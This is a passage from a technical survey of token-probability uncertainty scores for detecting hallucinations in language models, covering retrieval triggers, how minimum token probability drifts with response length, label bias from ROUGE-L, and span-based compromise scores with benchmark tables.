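On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions, unnecessary searches reduced accuracy. One search at the start lowered it from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE's best settings still triggered a search for 40% to 80% of sentences across the datasets, so low token probabilities were common in these texts. FLARE brought no significant gain on a dataset of short conversations or on one of open-ended explanations.

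Later methods changed what triggers a search. The tutorial *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents two of them. DRAGIN decides when to search based on the model's information needs as it writes, and SeaKR measures uncertainty from the model's internal states. DRAGIN's trigger combines a token's entropy with how much later tokens attend to it, so the trigger resembles a concept filter but needs no list of concepts.

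Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, argue that such triggers often fire too late. They examined 100 of DRAGIN's answers by hand and found that in about a third, the search came after the text had already gone wrong. Their method, ETC, responds to sudden changes in entropy instead of its level. It removes common words and computes the second difference of the remaining entropies,

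$$\Delta^2 H_t = H_{t+2} - 2H_{t+1} + H_t ,$$

and searches when a smoothed version of this is large in either direction. If the entropies of three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 2.5, the second difference is 2.4. If they rise steadily from 1.0 to 1.5 to 2.0, it is 0. The rule therefore ignores a gradual increase in doubt, however high it gets.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on four collections of general questions. The table gives an average of their scores, where 1 is perfect.

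| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.257 | 0.310 |
| One search at the start | 0.271 | 0.375 |
| FLARE | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| DRAGIN | 0.307 | 0.320 |
| ETC | 0.344 | 0.420 |

FLARE did worse than not searching on both models and on Vicuna-13B. The test used a simple keyword search over Wikipedia, as FLARE's original test on 2WikiMultihopQA did, so the search engine is unlikely to explain why the results differ. The two tests used different models, and a threshold that suits one model's probabilities may not suit another's.

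Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, found similar results with three sizes of the open model OLMo 2. On two collections of two-step questions, FLARE was worse than a single search at the start in all six comparisons, and worse than no search in four. With GPT-4.1, it was worse than no search on both collections. ETC, which did best in the tests by Li and colleagues, was worse than a single search in four of the six OLMo comparisons. In one example, the model named the wrong film director, Mario Camerini, and DRAGIN assigned low uncertainty to that name but high uncertainty to "II", a token copied from the question.

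Min and colleagues replaced token probabilities with counts from OLMo's training text. Their method extracts pairs of names from each sentence and counts how often both names occur close together in about 4 trillion tokens of that text. They take the minimum count over the pairs because one unsupported claim is enough to make a sentence suspect, the same reason Varshney and colleagues gave for taking the minimum over tokens. If the minimum is zero, the method runs a search. With the 7B model, it answered 32.7% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly, compared with 25.3% for the best of the uncertainty methods. A count of zero can also mean that the training text used another name for the same thing, such as "NYC" for "New York City".

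Some evidence supports simple triggers. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a comparison of 35 methods for deciding when to search, in which simple uncertainty estimates often matched or beat complex pipelines. Min and colleagues found that FLARE raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 7B from 55.2% to 63.4% on PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical research questions. However, FLARE used 517 tokens per question, compared with 55 for their own method, because technical terms kept triggering searches. A concept filter would not prevent these false alarms, since technical terms are among the spans it keeps.

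## Short answers and long responses

In the retrieval experiments, technical terms kept triggering unnecessary searches. A long response contains more of these terms than a short one, so the minimum token probability depends on a response's length as well as its correctness.

### Why the extreme drifts with length

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the tokens in correct text have a probability below some threshold. If tokens were independent, the chance that a correct text of $T$ tokens contains at least one of them would be

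$$1-(1-q)^T.$$

When $q$ is 1%, the chance is 5% in a text of 5 tokens, 39% in 50 and 87% in 200.

The extreme value itself also grows, but slowly. Suppose surprisal follows an exponential distribution with mean $\beta$, so the share of tokens with a surprisal above $x$ is $e^{-x/\beta}$. Sort the $T$ surprisals from smallest to largest. The smallest averages $\beta/T$. An exponential distribution has no memory, so the gap to the next value behaves like the smallest of $T-1$ new draws and averages $\beta/(T-1)$. The gaps continue in this way until the last one, which averages $\beta$. Adding them up gives the expected maximum:

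$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_t s_t\right] = \beta\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{T}\right) \approx \beta\,(\ln T + 0.577).$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5, the share of tokens with a probability below $u$ is $u^2$, so 1% of tokens fall below 0.1.

| Length in tokens | Chance of a token below 0.1 | Expected maximum surprisal | Expected mean surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 39% | 2.25 | 0.50 |
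| 200 | 87% | 2.94 | 0.50 |

Each doubling of length adds $\beta \ln 2$, or 0.35, to the expected maximum, while the expected mean stays the same. The maximum grows at the same rate even if only the tail of the distribution is exponential. If the share of tokens above $x$ is $c\,e^{-x/\beta}$ for large $x$, the expected maximum of a long text is about $\beta(\ln(cT) + 0.577)$.

A fixed threshold therefore can't suit all lengths. To flag 10% of correct texts in this model, a user would need a threshold of 0.14 for 5-token texts and 0.023 for 200-token texts. The token "Karl" in the bridge sentence, with its probability of 0.08, would fall below the threshold for 5-token texts but not the one for 200-token texts.

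These figures are only a guide because real tokens aren't independent. Improbable tokens often cluster, for instance in a passage on an unfamiliar subject. If the improbable 1% always came in runs of four, a 200-token text would contain half a run on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 39% instead of 87%. Even without independence, the minimum probability tends to fall as texts get longer, because adding tokens can lower it but never raise it.

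### Mean and minimum on question answering

Qiao and colleagues compared the two rules directly. They had four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral) answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, using greedy decoding. The datasets were TriviaQA; Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches; SQuAD, whose questions are about a passage; and CoQA, whose questions form a conversation about a passage. The prompt included the passage for SQuAD and CoQA. Testing each model on each dataset gave 16 settings.

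Qiao and colleagues judged each answer by comparing it with reference answers in two ways. The first uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Precision is the share of the response that this sequence covers, recall is the share of the reference, and F1 combines the two. An answer counts as correct if its F1 is at least 0.5. The second converts both texts into vectors with a sentence encoder and counts the answer as correct if their similarity is at least 0.9. The table shows AUROCs under the similarity labels, averaged over the four models.

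| Collection | Mean surprisal | Minimum token probability | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70.2% | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| TriviaQA | 81.3% | 83.2% | 81.6% |
| SQuAD | 49.8% | 70.6% | 46.7% |
| CoQA | 46.9% | 68.9% | 45.9% |
| All 16 settings | 62.1% | 75.2% | 61.4% |

The minimum beat mean surprisal in 14 of the 16 settings under both kinds of label. Under the ROUGE-L labels, the minimum averaged 74.8% overall and mean surprisal averaged 63.9%. Mean entropy stayed close to mean surprisal, so the minimum's advantage seems to come from the aggregation rule, not from the difference between surprisal and entropy.

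On TriviaQA, the minimum and the mean differed by at most 1.4 points for Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Only Mistral showed a clear gap, with 88.8% for the minimum and 79.7% for the mean. When a short reply contains little besides a name, the mean includes few other tokens that could dilute the signal.

Results on other question-answering collections also favored the minimum, but less consistently. On HotpotQA, the minimum beat the mean by 6.2 points for Llama 2 and 3.5 for Qwen2.5, but trailed it by 3.8 for Gemma 2. The minimum was also the best of Qiao and colleagues' baselines on three more sets of short factual questions, with AUROCs of 71.1% on WebQuestions, 82.0% on PopQA and 61.5% on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure comes from a single model.

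Qiao and colleagues then measured the length effect on correct answers alone, because wrong answers are often longer and including them would make it hard to tell a length effect from real error detection. The first column of figures shows the rank correlation between risk score and word count. For the other two columns, they set each threshold to catch 80% of the wrong answers and counted the correct answers it flagged.

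| Score | Correlation with word count | Correct answers flagged, shortest quarter | Correct answers flagged, longest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | −0.08 | 57% | 54% |
| Minimum token probability | 0.22 | 40% | 67% |

The minimum outperformed the mean on the shortest quarter of responses but did worse on the longest. The mean's performance varied less with length, but at this threshold it flagged more than half of the correct answers in both quarters.

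Thresholds also transferred poorly between collections. When Qiao and colleagues chose the best threshold for the minimum on one collection and applied it to the other three, balanced accuracy averaged only 64.3%. One possible reason is that typical answer length differs between collections.

### When a long right answer counts as wrong

On SQuAD and CoQA, mean surprisal had AUROCs well below 50% for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 but above 50% for Gemma 2 and Mistral, a difference the averages across models don't show.

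| Score and label | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, mean, similarity labels | 38.8% | 33.6% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| SQuAD, mean, ROUGE-L labels | 47.6% | 46.8% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| SQuAD, minimum, similarity labels | 75.2% | 54.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| CoQA, mean, similarity labels | 32.3% | 30.4% | 58.1% | 67.0% |
| CoQA, mean, ROUGE-L labels | 37.4% | 41.2% | 60.1% | 64.6% |
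| CoQA, minimum, similarity labels | 73.1% | 57.0% | 67.4% | 78.0% |

The more likely explanation is that the labels penalized long answers, but Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 may really have been more confident when they were wrong.

ROUGE-L shows how this happens. Suppose the reference has $r$ words and the response has $n$ words, including all of the reference in the right order. Recall is 1 and precision is $r/n$, so

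$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{n+r},$$

which is at least 0.5 only if $n \le 3r$. If the reference is "1937", the reply "In 1937" has an F1 of 0.67 and counts as correct. "It opened in 1937" has an F1 of 0.40 and counts as wrong. The longer reply also tends to have a lower mean surprisal, because its easy words dilute any doubt about the year. Answers that are right but wordy then fall into the wrong class with low risk scores.

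A simple formula shows how much damage this can do. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of answers labeled wrong that are actually right, and assume that every answer labeled right is right. Let $A$ be the AUROC that the score would have on the truly wrong answers. Let $B$ be the chance that a mislabeled answer has a higher risk score than one labeled right. The measured AUROC is

$$(1-\epsilon)A + \epsilon B.$$

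Suppose $A$ is 75% and $\epsilon$ is 60%. If the label errors are unrelated to the score, $B$ is 50% and the measured AUROC is 60%. Random errors can pull the measured AUROC towards 50% but not below it. If the mislabeled answers are long and have low mean surprisal, $B$ might be 10%, and the measured AUROC would fall to 36%.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that label errors independent of the score add noise, while errors that share a cause with the score systematically shift its AUROC up or down. They tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, with seven ways of deciding whether an answer is correct. They also collected human labels for 450 answers, with four annotators per answer.

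Labels from a language model judge agreed best with human labels. Most word-overlap and embedding labels agreed poorly, partly because the result depended heavily on the chosen threshold. Santilli and colleagues also tested answer length alone as an uncertainty score. It was competitive under word-overlap and embedding labels but came last under labels from model judges.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured how much perplexity's AUROC depends on the labels. It compared ROUGE-L labels, with a lower threshold of 0.3, against labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the AUROC for prompts without example answers.

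| Collection | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, model judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70.9% | 70.0% | 85.2% | 58.4% |
| SQuAD | 70.3% | 68.7% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| TriviaQA | 73.3% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 62.7% |

For Mistral on Natural Questions, perplexity looked 27 points better with the ROUGE-L labels than with the judge's labels. This is the opposite of the bias that would explain the SQuAD and CoQA results, and it shows that the bias can go either way. Responses longer than 100 tokens always scored below the 0.3 threshold, whether or not they were true.

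Whether ROUGE-L labels help or hurt perplexity as a detector should depend on whether a model's long answers have high or low perplexity. Janiak and colleagues report a correlation between perplexity and length of 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral. The negative correlation should have made ROUGE-L labels hurt perplexity's measured performance on Mistral, but they helped it. The correlations may come from a different prompting setup. They are also Pearson correlations on raw perplexity, which is an exponential, so a few extreme values can dominate them.

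Three annotators also labeled 200 of Mistral's answers as a check on the automatic labels. The judge reached an F1 of 0.83 against their verdicts, and ROUGE-L reached 0.57. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

These findings also weaken the case for the minimum. It gives longer answers a higher risk, and the labels that Qiao and colleagues used tend to mark long answers as wrong, so the labels can make the minimum look more accurate than it is. In the example above, if a mislabeled answer had a 90% chance of a higher risk score than a right one, a score with a true AUROC of 75% would have a measured AUROC of 84%. Part of the minimum's 13-point lead may come from length, especially on SQuAD and CoQA, where the lead is largest. SimpleQA is an exception because a model judge labeled its answers.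 The minimum was still the best of the existing methods there, but its AUROC was only 61.5%.

The length effect is partly real, because response length itself helps predict hallucination. With judge labels and five example answers in the prompt, Janiak and colleagues found that length alone had an average AUROC of 69.3% for Mistral, better than perplexity's 63.5%. For Llama, length reached 67.1% and perplexity 78.4%. Models tend to write more when they get an answer wrong, possibly because they elaborate on the first mistake. A score that rises with length can therefore detect some hallucinations even if it measures no uncertainty about the facts.

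Length bias in the labels also affects the false-alarm figures for correct answers. If long answers rarely count as correct, even the longest quarter of the correct answers is probably fairly short, and the minimum's false-alarm rate on full paragraphs may be higher than the 67% it reached in that quarter.

### Responses of a paragraph or more

Qiao and colleagues tested longer text on two collections with human labels, which avoids the problem with reference answers. They used 899 responses by Llama 2 models from the first collection, RAGTruth, and 411 of these contained at least one hallucinated span. They scored each response with the matching Llama 2 model. The table shows AUROCs.

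| Kind of response | Mean surprisal | Minimum token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 48.4% | 41.0% |
| Summaries | 48.5% | 50.7% |
| Prose written from data | 25.8% | 38.8% |
| All 899 responses | 47.3% | 42.8% |

Overall, both rules did worse than guessing. The minimum was especially poor on responses from the 13-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 33.7%. Both rules did worse than guessing even on the 254 responses with what the annotators called evident baseless information, where the AUROC was 41.8% for the minimum and 45.4% for the mean.

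Length may explain the result for the mean. A response counts as hallucinated if any part of it is, so longer responses are more likely to get that label, just as they are more likely to contain an improbable token. If mean surprisal also falls as responses get longer, hallucinated responses will tend to have lower means. Length should help the minimum, because its risk score rises with length, so its poor result needs another explanation.

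The least likely token was inside a span that annotators had marked in only about 1% of the 411 hallucinated responses, so the minimum almost always measured something unrelated to the error. One of the three least likely tokens was inside a marked span in about 25% of the responses.

This seems to conflict with Snel and Oh's finding, also on RAGTruth, that the first token of a hallucinated span is unusually uncertain, but both can be true. A token more surprising than 99% of tokens has only a 13% chance of being more surprising than all of 200 others, if the tokens are independent. Many response openings and transitions can be worded in several ways, so the lowest-probability token can easily be in one of them.

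The second collection was FELM, which has 847 open-ended responses in five areas: world knowledge, science, writing and recommendations, reasoning, and mathematics. Annotators judged each response segment by segment and labeled the whole response as hallucinated if any segment was false. That rule should suit the minimum, which also depends on the single worst position. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 each scored all the responses by teacher forcing. The AUROCs are averages over the five areas.

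| Score | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 60.8% | 57.9% | 53.2% | 57.3% |
| Minimum token probability | 53.9% | 46.3% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| Mean token entropy | 60.8% | 61.9% | 66.8% | 63.2% |

The minimum was no better than guessing, and its AUROC fell to 44.5% when Qiao and colleagues pooled all 847 responses. Mean entropy was the best of the three scores, although it only matched mean surprisal on the short answers.

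Teacher forcing makes it hard to tell how much of this is due to length. In the GPT-3 biographies, using a different scoring model hurt maximum surprisal much more than entropy, and the FELM results follow the same pattern. FELM therefore shows that the minimum is a poor score for long responses written by another model, but not how well it would work on a model's own long responses.

This objection applies less to the RAGTruth test because the scoring models came from the same families as the models that wrote the text, although differences in version or prompt could still matter. The objection does not apply to the negative result from Qin and colleagues, because Llama 3 8B scored its own long answers.

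Qiao and colleagues also scored 2,699 English-to-Thai translations, 102 of which professional annotators had labeled as hallucinated. Mean surprisal had an AUROC of 69.4% with Qwen2.5 and 70.0% with Gemma 2, compared with 58.5% and 61.2% for the minimum. This supports the earlier machine translation results, where averaging worked well on errors that affected much of the output. On 443 Japanese responses, only 28 of them hallucinated, the mean did better with one model and the minimum with the other.

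### Perplexity across kinds of task

*OpenHalDet* covers a wider range of tasks, comparing 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Its single-response probability scores include perplexity but not minimum token probability. Each model answers the questions itself, so perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about its own response. GPT-4o-mini labels the responses using the reference answers, and the benchmark drops refusals. The table gives perplexity's AUROC for each kind of task.

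| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, 8 datasets | 76.0% | 71.2% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| RAGTruth | 70.8% | 62.1% | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Summaries | 64.4% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 54.1% |
| Mathematics | 78.3% | 66.6% | 63.0% | 77.6% |
| Science problems | 64.5% | 51.3% | 64.8% | 55.3% |
| Code | 63.8% | 54.4% | 57.8% | 67.8% |
| Tool use | 83.2% | 65.8% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
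| Multilingual multiple choice | 69.2% | 79.1% | 59.9% | 73.7% |

Length alone doesn't explain these differences. Perplexity worked fairly well on GSM8K, a set of word problems that models solve in several steps, with AUROCs from 67% to 77%. On the short-answer datasets, its AUROC ranged from 76% to 91% on TriviaQA but only from 56% to 69% on TruthfulQA. The questions in TruthfulQA tend to elicit common misconceptions, which a model can repeat with high confidence.

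Averaged over all 17 datasets, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 64.8% to 73.2% across the four models. On every model it beat semantic entropy, which needs several sampled responses, by 4 to 13 points. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the models' internal states, beat perplexity on all four, averaging 73.3% to 78.4%.

There is reason to be careful with the benchmark's weaker results. None of the AUROCs in its table of results by task is below 50%, although many are only just above it. A detector with no information should land below 50% about half the time. The benchmark may have reversed the scores behind any AUROCs that fell below 50%, which would make a score that ranks answers the wrong way round look mildly useful. On SQuAD and CoQA, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 60% to 78%. If those figures aren't reversed, they support the idea that overlap and similarity labels caused the results below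 50% that Qiao and colleagues found.

The RAGTruth figures for perplexity also differ, at 62% to 74% against 47.3%. *OpenHalDet* used newer models, had them write new responses and relied on a model judge instead of human annotators. The difference could come from any of these changes, or from reversed scores.

### Correcting a score for length

Mean surprisal still varies with response length, even though it is divided by the number of tokens. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this trend on translation, summarization and mathematics, using 2,000 examples from each dataset. When Llama 3.1 8B translated from Czech, German, French and Russian, perplexity and mean token entropy were both lower for longer outputs. One likely cause is that the opening words of a text are the hardest to predict, and a longer text spreads their surprisal over more tokens.

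Translation quality depended much less on length. Vashurin and colleagues call it largely independent, although 45 of the 72 trends in their table are statistically significant, some upwards and some downwards. If quality doesn't change with length, any trend in the uncertainty score is a distortion, and they remove it with a regression. They fit a straight line to uncertainty as a function of length,

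$$\hat{u} = \alpha T + \gamma,$$

and use the residual $u - \hat{u}$ as the new score.

Suppose a line fitted to mean surprisal starts at 0.50 and falls by 0.001 per token. It predicts 0.45 for a 50-token translation and 0.30 for a 200-token one. If both have an actual mean surprisal of 0.40, subtracting the prediction gives the short one a corrected score of −0.05 and the long one 0.10. The long translation now looks riskier because its mean surprisal is higher than usual for its length.

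For some tasks, length is related to quality, so removing the whole length trend would discard useful information. On GSM8K, accuracy fell as solutions got longer, since harder problems need more steps. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line, which predicts quality $\hat{q}$ from length, and use $u - \hat{u} - \hat{q}$ as the score. Unlike the plain correction for translation, this version needs some examples with quality labels.

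They measured the gain with the prediction-rejection ratio, which shows how much the average quality of the remaining outputs rises as a user discards the most uncertain ones. It is 0 for random discarding and 1 for perfect discarding. On average, the correction raised perplexity's ratio by 0.05 on translations scored with the COMET quality metric, 0.09 on GSM8K and 0.01 on news summaries. The best uncorrected methods had ratios between 0.35 and 0.54 on translation. The summed surprisal of the whole output, which rises strongly with length, gained 0.09 on translation.

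Vashurin and colleagues didn't test the minimum token probability. Its drift with response length $T$ should be easy to model by regressing on $\ln T$ rather than $T$, because the expected maximum surprisal grows with the logarithm of length. This correction could remove the average drift, but it couldn't detect an error if harmless tokens in the same response were less probable than the erroneous one.

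## Scores between the extreme and the mean

Even when corrected for length, the minimum token probability depends on a single token, so a rare but correct word can appear more uncertain than an invented name. The mean has the opposite fault because it weights every token equally. Several scores between the two use the most uncertain part of a response, but that part is larger than a single token.

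### Five compromises on two sentences

The main compromises are:

- A quantile of the token log-probabilities sorts them from lowest to highest and takes the value a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way up. At $\alpha = 0$ it is the minimum, and at 0.5 it is the median.
- The mean of the $k$ worst tokens averages the $k$ highest surprisals, wherever they occur. At $k = 1$ it is the maximum surprisal, and at $k = T$ it is the mean.
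- The worst window averages every run of $w$ neighbouring tokens or words and keeps the least confident run.
- The worst word pair is a window of exactly two whole words.
- The worst sentence mean averages within each sentence and keeps the least confident sentence.

Two earlier examples, the false bridge sentence and the true sentence "The viaduct was conceived by Anna Lindt and opened in 1934", show how these scores differ. In the true sentence, "conceived" had a probability of 0.04. Suppose "Anna" has 0.75, "Lindt" 0.90, "19" 0.90 and "34" 0.70, and the other tokens keep their probabilities from the bridge sentence. The table gives each sentence's risk score alone and inside a 130-token passage whose other tokens all have a surprisal of 0.1.

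| Score | Bridge, alone | Viaduct, alone | Bridge, in passage | Viaduct, in passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum surprisal | 2.53 | 3.22 | 2.53 | 3.22 |
| Mean of the two highest surprisals | 2.32 | 1.79 | 2.32 | 1.79 |
| Quantile at 0.1, as a surprisal | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worst word pair | 1.08 | 0.69 | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| Worst sentence mean | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Mean surprisal | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

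The maximum ranks the true sentence as riskier than the bridge sentence, both when the sentences stand alone and when they appear in the passage. Every other score ranks the bridge sentence as riskier when the sentences stand alone, but the gap between the means falls from 0.109 to 0.011 in the passage.

The quantile misses the error completely in the passage. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it skips the worst tenth of the tokens, about one token in a sentence of 13 but about 13 in a passage of 130, and the whole error is shorter than that. A quantile with $\alpha$ above 0 therefore tends to miss short errors in long texts, much as the mean does, but it doesn't drift with length as the maximum does. Scores with a fixed $k$ or a fixed window width can still detect the error at any length, but a longer text gives them more chances to flag uncertain tokens that are harmless.

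### Quantiles for deciding when to ask a larger model

Gupta and colleagues tested quantiles in their cascades, where a small model passes some questions to a larger one. They used two sizes of FLAN-T5 on 17 datasets. For each rule that chose which questions to pass on, they plotted the combined system's quality against the share passed on and measured the area under the curve.

Summing token surprisal tends to reject long outputs, since every token adds to the total, while averaging it tends to reject short ones. The French-to-English translations studied help explain the bias against short outputs. The model's average token probability rises with position in the output, so a short translation has fewer high-probability late tokens to offset its less probable early ones.

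Passing long outputs to the larger model is partly justified. The longest translations often contained repetition, and an ideal rule based on how much the larger model would improve each translation also tended to pass on long ones, though less strongly than the sum did. The minimum token probability flagged repetitions and "??", the mark for unknown tokens, because both tended to have low probabilities. The quantile at 0.8 flagged short outputs such as "Obama lays out his reform plan".

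The table shows the change in the area under the curve compared with passing on questions at random.

| Task | Sum | Average | Minimum | Quantile at 0.4 | Quantile at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +5.1% | +7.3% |
| TriviaQA | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +4.8% | +2.4% |
| SQuAD | +2.2% | +1.7% | +2.2% | −0.5% | −0.7% |
| TyDiQA, questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.0% | −9.7% |
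| Translation, French to English | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.2% |

No single quantile performed best in every case. The minimum and the sum gave similar results, probably because a few very unlikely tokens make up most of the sum and both scores rise with length.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about hallucination, because a good cascade rule finds the questions that the larger model would answer better, and those aren't always the ones the small model got wrong. On TriviaQA the area was below 0.09 for every rule in the table, so even the larger model probably failed on most of the hardest questions, and sending it those questions probably didn't help much.

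Because the best quantile varied, Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network on several quantiles together with the sum and the average. The network improved on random choice by 15.5% on TriviaQA and 10.4% on MNLI, more than any fixed rule, and stayed close to the best fixed rule on most other tasks. However, it needs training examples for each task.

### The least confident pair of words

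Qiao and colleagues designed Lowest Span Confidence to smooth out isolated surprises without training anything. It takes four steps:

1. Join the tokens into text and split it into words at the spaces. Punctuation stays attached to its word.
2. Average the probabilities of the tokens in each word. Call the result $q_k$ for word $k$.
3. Average each word's value with that of the next word, giving both words equal weight.
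4. Keep the lowest of these pair averages and take its negative logarithm as the risk score.

In symbols,

$$R = -\ln \min_{k} \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}.$$

If the response has one word, the score is $-\ln q_1$. The bridge sentence has eleven words because "19", "37" and the full stop form a single word.

| Word | Average token probability | Average with the next word |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.95 | 0.96 |
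| bridge | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| was | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| designed | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| by | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Karl | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Brandt | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| and | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| opened | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| in | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 1937. | 0.67 | |

The pair with the lowest average probability is "Karl Brandt", with an average of 0.34 and a risk of 1.08. In the viaduct sentence, the neighbours of "conceived" have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.98, so the lowest pair average is 0.50 and the risk is only 0.69. The method also returns the words in the lowest pair, so a user can see where to look.

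Averaging token probabilities within a word can hide an uncertain token. In "1937.", the token "37" has a probability of 0.12, but the high-probability tokens "19" and the full stop raise the word's average to 0.67. If the designer's name had been certain, the lowest pair would have been "and opened", and the method would have flagged the wrong words. A geometric mean within the word gives 0.47, which would make "in 1937." the lowest pair. In the experiments this change made little difference, raising AUROC from 59.6% to 60.4% on FELM, the collection of open-ended responses, and lowering it from 58.7% to 57.2% on RAGTruth.

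A doubtful name is also hard to catch when its first word determines the rest. If "Joe" has a probability of 0.10 and "Biden" 0.99, the pair averages 0.55, so the name looks more certain than the harmless "conceived", at 0.50. Averaging hides an isolated doubtful name as well as an isolated odd word.

### Why the arithmetic mean works better on long text

If a word has confidence $q$ and its neighbour has confidence $n$, their arithmetic mean is at least $n/2$, so the risk, which is the negative log of that mean, can't exceed $\ln(2/n)$. When $n = 0.98$, that limit is 0.71, even if $q$ is practically zero. Risk based on the geometric mean, $\sqrt{qn}$, has no such limit, because that mean goes to zero along with $q$.

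If a harmless word has a probability of 0.001 and its neighbours each have 0.98, the arithmetic mean of the word and either neighbour is 0.49 and the geometric mean is 0.03. For the invented name "Karl Brandt", the means are 0.34 and 0.22. The name therefore scores as riskier than the harmless word under the arithmetic mean but less risky under the geometric mean.

A short answer seldom contains such a word, but a response of several hundred words often does. This fits Qiao and colleagues' results. On short answers, the choice of mean for the pair changed AUROC by at most 0.3 points. On RAGTruth, AUROC was 58.7% with the arithmetic mean, 38.3% with the geometric mean and 37.6% with the harmonic mean. Using only the worst word gave 37.5%, so in long text the geometric mean of a pair is in effect a worst-word score.

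### How wide the worst part should be

Qiao and colleagues varied the size of the scored part while keeping the responses and probabilities the same. The table gives AUROCs, with similarity labels for question answering and human labels for the other two collections.

| Part scored | Question answering | RAGTruth | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst token | 75.2% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| Worst two neighbouring tokens | 77.5% | 56.8% | 54.8% |
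| Worst word | 80.7% | 37.5% | 56.5% |
| Worst two words anywhere | 82.0% | 43.7% | 58.4% |
| Worst two neighbouring words | 79.9% | 58.7% | 59.6% |
| Worst three neighbouring words | 78.1% | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| Worst five neighbouring words | 74.8% | 61.6% | 61.5% |
| Worst sentence | 68.7% | 67.1% | 58.0% |
| Whole response (mean surprisal) | 62.1% | 47.3% | 57.3% |

As the window widens beyond one word, AUROC falls steadily on short answers but keeps rising on RAGTruth up to a full sentence. A two-word window does reasonably well on all three collections but isn't the best on any.

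Chance explains much of the difference between scoring neighbouring words and scoring words anywhere in a response. Suppose 1% of the words in correct text are improbable and occur independently. A 200-word response then has about a 60% chance of containing at least two of them, but only a 2% chance that two are adjacent. Requiring improbable words to be adjacent therefore removes most of these false alarms. Hallucinated spans in RAGTruth are also typically six or eight tokens long, so an error is more likely to fill a window. A short answer has few correct but improbable words to exclude, so the requirement only loses information.

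Qiao and colleagues shuffled the token probabilities within each answer to test whether position matters. Shuffling lowered the pair's AUROC on question answering from 79.9% to 75.7%, and shifting the word boundaries lowered it to 77.0%. Using groups of random size lowered it by only one point.

The word pair also locates errors better than the minimum does. In 14% of the 411 hallucinated RAGTruth responses, it overlapped a span that annotators had marked, compared with 5% for the worst word and 1% for the worst token. One response included the claim that "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", but in the source, India had opposed American involvement. The method picked out "opposed Indian" and ranked the response as riskier than 99.9% of comparable ones, while perplexity placed it at the 39.5th percentile.

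### How much of the gain to believe

The RAGTruth figures need careful reading because they pool three tasks. Minimum token probability had an AUC-PR of 78% on prose written from data and only 24% on answers to questions, though it did worse than guessing on both. The AUC-PR of guessing equals the share of texts that contain a hallucination, so most of the data-based texts must contain one and most of the answers must not. A score can therefore do well on the pooled set partly by assigning higher risk to data-based texts.

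| RAGTruth task | Worst word pair | Worst sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 62.4% | 53.7% |
| Summaries | 50.3% | 54.0% |
| Prose written from data | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| All responses pooled | 58.7% | 67.1% |

The worst-sentence score reaches 67.1% on the pooled set but no more than 60.4% on any single task, so some of its advantage must come from distinguishing between tasks. The word-pair score is useful only for question answering. Qiao and colleagues also compared 8,142 pairs of responses, one hallucinated and one not, matched for task, scoring model and approximate length. The word-pair score ranked the hallucinated response as riskier in 52.3% of these pairs, and the score using two words from anywhere in the response did so in 43.4%.

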